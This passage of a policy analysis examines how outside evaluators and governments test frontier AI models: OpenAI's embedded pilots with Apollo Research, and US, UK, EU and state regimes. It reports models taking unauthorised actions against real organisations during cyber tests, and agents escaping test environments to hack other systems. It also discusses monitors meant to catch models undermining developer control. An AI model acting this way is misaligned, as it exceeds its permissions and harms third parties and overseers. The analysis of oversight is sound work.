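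Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will instead help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Such work could make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public an independent check on them.

Critics quickly objected to the terms. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, argued that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff may describe a model differently than they would to a visitor.

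If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Anyone who wanted to raise a concern privately would probably find another route. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

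### "One part of one model's training"

In early December, Apollo Research and OpenAI disagreed publicly about the scope of their pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while they were still discussing it.

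Apollo Research had planned to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for undermining their developer's control.
- Strong tests do not lead models to attempt it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Records from one part of one model's training could help Apollo Research check the claim about training rewards, but they would be of very little use for checking what models had done during internal use. If OpenAI intends to keep the scope that narrow, Nightingale is right that Apollo can't properly assess the claims it was hired to examine.

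Chen's word "initial" allows for more access later, and OpenAI had said the work would have two stages. But for the first stage it had promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with records of internal monitoring. That is broader than access to one part of one model's training, although the word "selected" gave OpenAI considerable freedom to choose what to share. The dispute might have been avoided if the agreement had listed the models and records that Apollo Research needed for each claim.

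EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo Research had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. The talks were continuing as of 5 December. They matter to OpenAI beyond this pilot because it opposes government-led oversight and argues that outside groups such as Apollo Research can do the checking instead, which will persuade few people if those groups say they can't see enough.

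### The dismissed researchers

Embedded evaluators rely on employees being willing to explain how a company works. A dispute at OpenAI in October raised doubts about how freely employees can speak. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Some of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for it.

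In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies that they had followed the working norms of the time and were not the source of a leak to The Information. They argued that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts, both of which the company had previously encouraged.

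*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The researchers' letter gives only one side of an employment dispute, and a company may have good reasons for a dismissal but be unable to discuss them. But even if the dismissals were justified, staff who don't know what they're allowed to share may avoid outsiders. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell an embedded evaluator.

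Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral, but the argument doesn't depend on who was right about the dismissals. OpenAI employs the people who know most about its models and also decides which of them an evaluator may interview.

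### How independent the reviewers are

Money is the most obvious threat to a reviewer's independence. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but a company can also influence an evaluator as a possible buyer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned the idea down. Evaluators should therefore disclose serious takeover talks as well as fees.

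An evaluator may also soften its criticism because it wants the company to invite it back. The public record is somewhat reassuring. METR published an unfavourable judgement of Anthropic's evidence in the spring, and Anthropic still gave it extensive access in the autumn. Meinke criticised OpenAI during the pilot. But outsiders can't see what criticism evaluators withheld or which evaluators companies chose not to invite. Multi-year contracts, or letting someone other than the company choose the reviewer, would make it harder for a company to punish a critical review.

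Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Balesni helped found Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. People with this experience can spot problems that a general auditor would miss, but they may find it awkward to criticise friends or a likely future employer. OpenAI's rules for the pilots cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for conflicts, so it has a say in who is independent enough to review it.

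The hardest problem is that readers have to trust conclusions drawn from evidence they can't see. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take complaints to it. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the organisation under review. A second outside evaluator could read the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules and publish a short opinion on whether it supports the conclusions. A second review would have been especially useful for METR's assessment of Anthropic, where even the people who had seen the evidence were unsure what it meant.

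The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare reviews and see, for example, which evaluators were able to publish results on unreleased models. They could then give less weight to a favourable finding based on narrow access.

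Neither the standard nor an evaluator's right to describe the restrictions on its work requires a company to open its records. Apollo Research has that right in its agreement with OpenAI, but OpenAI still decides how much of its models' training Apollo sees.

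## What can governments examine, and what do they publish?

Governments can examine much more than they publish. American agencies have tested frontier models before release, often using versions with fewer safeguards than customers get, but only because the developers agreed, as no federal law requires the tests. The European Commission can demand access to a model, but it could not enforce that power until August 2026.

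The table covers the main regimes as of 5 December 2026, along with the main bill before the US Congress.

| Regime | What officials can get | Binding? | Who runs the tests | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (US) | Models before and after release | No | CAISI, with other agencies | Selected reports |
| Executive order of June 2026 (US) | Up to 30 days with models that are strong at hacking | No | Federal officials | The order, but not the framework or the tests |
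| White House Accord (US) | Nothing new | No | The company and an outside auditor | What the company releases |
| SB 53 (California) | Reports on risks and incidents | Yes | The developer | A safety framework and a report on each new model |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar reports | Yes, from January 2027 | The developer | Safety protocols |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Full reports from private verifiers | Only if it passes | A licensed verifier | Redacted reports |
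| AI Act (EU) | Documents and access to models | Yes | The developer, but the Commission can run its own | Summaries, in some cases |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Models that developers agree to share | No | The institute | Selected reports and research |

### Testing by agreement in the United States

CAISI, the NIST centre that tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, gets unreleased models through agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic began sharing theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often reduce or remove a model's safeguards for these tests. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

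A company can withdraw from its agreement at any time. The Next Web notes that CAISI has no power to compel disclosure or block a release. A developer that found a dangerous ability in its own model could legally keep the model from CAISI and sell it anyway.

The public has seen few of the results. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The detailed assessments that followed in 2026 covered three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also covered Chinese models. The 2026 reports include American models mainly for comparison.

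The comparisons are still useful. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) sets public tests beside the centre's own unpublished coding test, PortBench:

| Model | SMT 2025, mathematics (public) | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (non-public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.0% | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
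| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 75.3% | 41.7% |

The mathematics test cannot reliably rank these models, since GLM-5.2 leads Mythos Preview by less than one standard error. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8, a gap of more than three standard errors. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

The two coding tests rank GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in opposite order. Opus leads by six points on SWE-bench Verified but trails by 17 on PortBench, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Anyone looking for an explanation can read the SWE-bench tasks, but PortBench's are available only to CAISI. In May, CAISI said it planned to release an in-depth description of PortBench, but the July report still describes it in two sentences.

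Otherwise the July report is more open than most system cards. CAISI says which tests are private and which safeguards were off. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its own setup. It also discloses that it used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

By November, this kind of publication seemed to have stopped. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre's name had also changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

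The centre has continued its work on methods in public. On 24 November it requested comments on a draft guide to uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Better methods help other evaluators, but a hospital or bank about to buy a model can't learn from them what the government found in that model.

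Federal purchasing may give the centre more influence than its agreements do. NIST lists a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement. A developer can refuse a testing centre's request with little consequence, but it could lose a sale if the request came from a large customer.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

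The AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model either. It publishes more about American models than CAISI does, including a report on Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

Governments can also test models quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%, so the average step is a better guide to the model's ability. The two institutes also explain that the network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

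The joint report scores GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. CAISI had scored it at 21.4% two weeks earlier. An outsider could rerun the test to try to explain this small difference, because both the benchmark and the model are open.

The institute has also reported failures in its own testing. It disclosed that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests in July (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. The disclosure is embarrassing, but it lets other testers avoid the same mistake.

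What the institute publishes still depends on its own choices and its arrangements with developers. Readers can't tell how many tests it has run without publishing a report.

### A 30-day window and a classified benchmark

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the security agencies a larger part in testing. It directed them to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

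Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, who get the model early so they can secure important systems. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for a basic outside evaluation.

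The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. The law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless describes the framework as voluntary with mandatory implications in the subtitle of its analysis, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Events in June support that reading. The government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they returned. A developer aware of this may not feel free to decline a review.

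The order gave officials 60 days to write the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that they went through a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and other companies at the White House on 4 August, and that the administration had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

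People familiar with the talks described parts of the framework to reporters. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models stay in secure environments with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees have limited use of them. Limiting employee use could be valuable because staff and internal agents might otherwise use a dangerous model while the government is still testing it.

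Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials, although CAISI can test those without anyone's permission. Developers of open-weight models avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on 9 September asking for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details to be published. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation released the letter (ARI, 2026), and its signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could help those companies shape the market.

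### Does a classified test restore accountability?

A classified test makes a participating developer accountable to the government, but it doesn't let the public check whether the government is testing well.

Governments have a good security reason to keep the test questions secret. A realistic hacking test may use flaws that nobody has fixed, copy networks that the government defends, or draw on what the NSA knows about foreign spies. Publishing those tasks would help attackers. A developer that knew the exact threshold might also train its model to score just below it. The NSA is probably better placed than any public test maker to judge whether a model could break into a well-defended system. Britain's institute could not determine this for Mythos Preview.

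But much of what the White House withheld is unrelated to test questions, including how long a review takes, who counts as a trusted partner, and whether a developer can contest the NSA's decision. Publishing these details would do little to help an attacker.

The first Trump administration drew a more sensible line between what to publish and what to keep secret in 2017, when it published the charter for deciding whether agencies should disclose software flaws they discover or keep them for spying. The charter named the agencies involved and the factors they weigh, but the flaws themselves stayed secret.

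The NSA also has a conflict of interest. Its staff break into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to them. The Next Web reported in May that the agency was already using Mythos, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. Nobody has shown that the conflict affects the agency's judgement, but it might lead the agency to favour early access for itself and a slow release for everyone else. A public rule on how the agency may use the models would ease that worry. The order requires limits on use but leaves the details to the framework.

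A classified government benchmark can contain errors that only people with security clearances could discover. If it had as many errors as FrontierMath did before its correction, officials could delay a safe model or clear a dangerous one. The order has no provision for an independent check of the benchmark. Staff from another agency or congressional investigators could repeat a sample of the tests without making them public.

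The White House could publish annual totals too. For example, it could report that agencies had reviewed 12 models, classed five as covered, typically taken 24 days per review and asked for changes to two models. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these figures, but a small developer would learn whether a review is routine, and Congress could ask questions about them.

The order's classified benchmark covers only hacking, so even if it works perfectly, it won't show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or whether it deceives its developer. CAISI's agreements cover more subjects, and it can use secret material without hiding the whole programme. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the AITE programme, elsewhere in NIST, will grade models on exclusive data. NIST announced that programme openly. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat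 from Massachusetts, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI because outsiders can see and question its work. The reports about CAISI suggest that a civilian agency also needs protection from the White House.

### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

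None of those layers includes a report to the government or the public. An auditor could find a serious fault, tell only the board and still fulfil the accord. OpenAI's embedded pilots go further, because the assessors will publish some of what they find.

The accord creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text mentions that the measures might eventually become laws or regulations. The accord's main value may be that six competitors have accepted outside audits in principle, which will make it harder for them to argue later that such audits are impossible.

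### California and New York

Two states have passed laws that bind developers, but neither law requires them to submit a model for testing. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though a company can comply by stating that it used none.

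California's officials see some safety information that the public doesn't. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

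New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and issue annual reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The two laws make it risky for a company to lie about its tests, but not to run poor ones. A developer could publish a weak safety framework, follow it exactly and report the results honestly.

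### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tries to address weak frameworks as well as broken promises. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July. Its five original cosponsors come from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the sponsors drew the act from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act.

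The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its demands increase with the size of the company:

| Developer | Threshold over three years | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | None, but it must report on each new model |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
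| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | A licensed verifier that also judges whether the framework is good enough |

The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, needs a licence from an under secretary in the Commerce Department. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry and must submit the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. Once a company hires a verifier, the company must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems whenever the verifier reasonably needs them. The assessment includes models that the company uses only internally. If the company limits access, the verifier must describe the limits in its report.

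A verifier must report at least every six months, and the company must respond. Suppose a verifier finds on 1 March that a company's monitoring misses many attempts at deception. It sends its report to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The company has until 15 March to tell the verifier what it will do about the problem, and the verifier has a week to judge whether that is enough. By 31 March, the company must send the government a formal response and put a redacted copy of the report on its website. The Belfer Center study found documented responses to only 14% of outside evaluators' significant findings, so this timetable could change how companies behave without any change to the tests.

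Companies may redact only what they reasonably need to, and they must explain each kind of redaction. But the permitted reasons are broad and include trade secrets and "risk-prevention mechanisms". Federal and participating state officials can ask the under secretary to review a redaction. The bill doesn't give researchers or customers that right, and it exempts the reports held by the Commerce Department from freedom of information requests.

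The bill has two other weaknesses. The first is its computing threshold. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The bill counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. If Kaplan's figure also includes that training, the bill would not cover some of the most capable models. The under secretary may raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, even though better training methods let developers do more with less computing power.

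The other is the standard that verifiers would apply, which is whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A catastrophe here means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer can measure how often a safeguard fails, but no test shows how much economic benefit would justify a one-in-10,000 chance of such an incident. Two competent verifiers could therefore agree on every measurement and still reach opposite conclusions.

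If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, sale or internal use with an order that takes effect as soon as the company receives it.

Anthropic has circulated a different bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month that evaluators would need no licence under Anthropic's draft, and that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Both bills use a similar standard of danger, but the FRONTIER Act would stop the model first and then let the company seek relief, while Anthropic's draft would let the model keep running until the government persuaded a judge. The FRONTIER Act's approach is better when the danger really is imminent, because letting a dangerous model run could kill people,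 whereas wrongly stopping a safe one loses the company money. Anthropic's version offers more protection against an official who wants to punish a company for political reasons.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the whole draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

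Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's text, which is still a company's proposal, is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### The European Union

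The EU's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers now in force. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The European Commission can first ask the developer for documents. If those aren't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can request access to the model or its source code and evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts. It can then require changes or restrict sales. The Next Web reported in August that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine developers for refusing access or supplying misleading information.

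Developers still do most of the testing. A company can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has not. The code asks signatories to have qualified outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their riskiest models. A company can skip the outside tests if its new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty.

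These two exceptions could make outside testing less common than the rule suggests, because the developer makes the first judgement about whether its model is similarly safe, and evaluators are in short supply. Both exceptions are reasonable on paper. Repeating every test for a minor update, for example, would waste scarce experts' time. The Commission can challenge a company that claims an exception on weak grounds.

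The public sees far less than the Commission does. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code. Under the code of practice, companies send the Commission a full report on each model but publish only a summary, and only when that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A European regulator could therefore read a detailed account of a failed test while European customers learn more from the report California requires than from anything published under the code.

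The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

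Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover those incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a released chatbot but not the test in which an unreleased model attacked another company. The exemption would be harder to invoke for models already on sale in Europe. A clear ruling would be valuable either way, since much of the danger now arises before release.

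### Who chooses the verifier, and who pays

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire its own verifier from the licensed organisations. The cost shouldn't be an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a months-long audit costs $1 million or more, and even $5 million a year would be about 0.15% of the smallest AI budget in the top category.

Verifiers may avoid upsetting their clients because they want to be hired again. Only a few companies are likely to be large enough to need a verifier, so a verifier might have just two clients and lose half its income by upsetting one. The bill requires verifiers to disclose their funding and manage conflicts of interest, but even a verifier that owns no shares in its client has a reason to keep the contract.

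Good evidence that this matters comes from another industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

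The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the adequacy of a safety framework. Even so, the experiment is a strong reason not to let AI developers both choose and pay their verifiers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and fund their work. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their AI spending, and the clearinghouse could assign the verifiers. Giving that job to the Commerce Department would be simpler, but the under secretary who licensed verifiers would be a political appointee. An administration in dispute with a company could assign it a hostile verifier, or threaten the licence of a verifier whose findings were too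 favourable to the company.

Under the bill, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company ignored its advice. This discourages careless approval but also encourages verifiers to list every conceivable weakness, which could make the important ones harder to spot.

The bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The exception is a death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few small organisations would accept work that might expose them to claims of more than $1 billion. But the bill would also protect negligent verifiers from these lawsuits. Capping damages at several times a verifier's annual fee instead would give it some financial reason to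 be careful.

Random assignment also needs enough capable verifiers. Company secrecy, the shortage of experts and the need for strong security will keep the number small at first. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many licensed verifiers exist and how independent they are.
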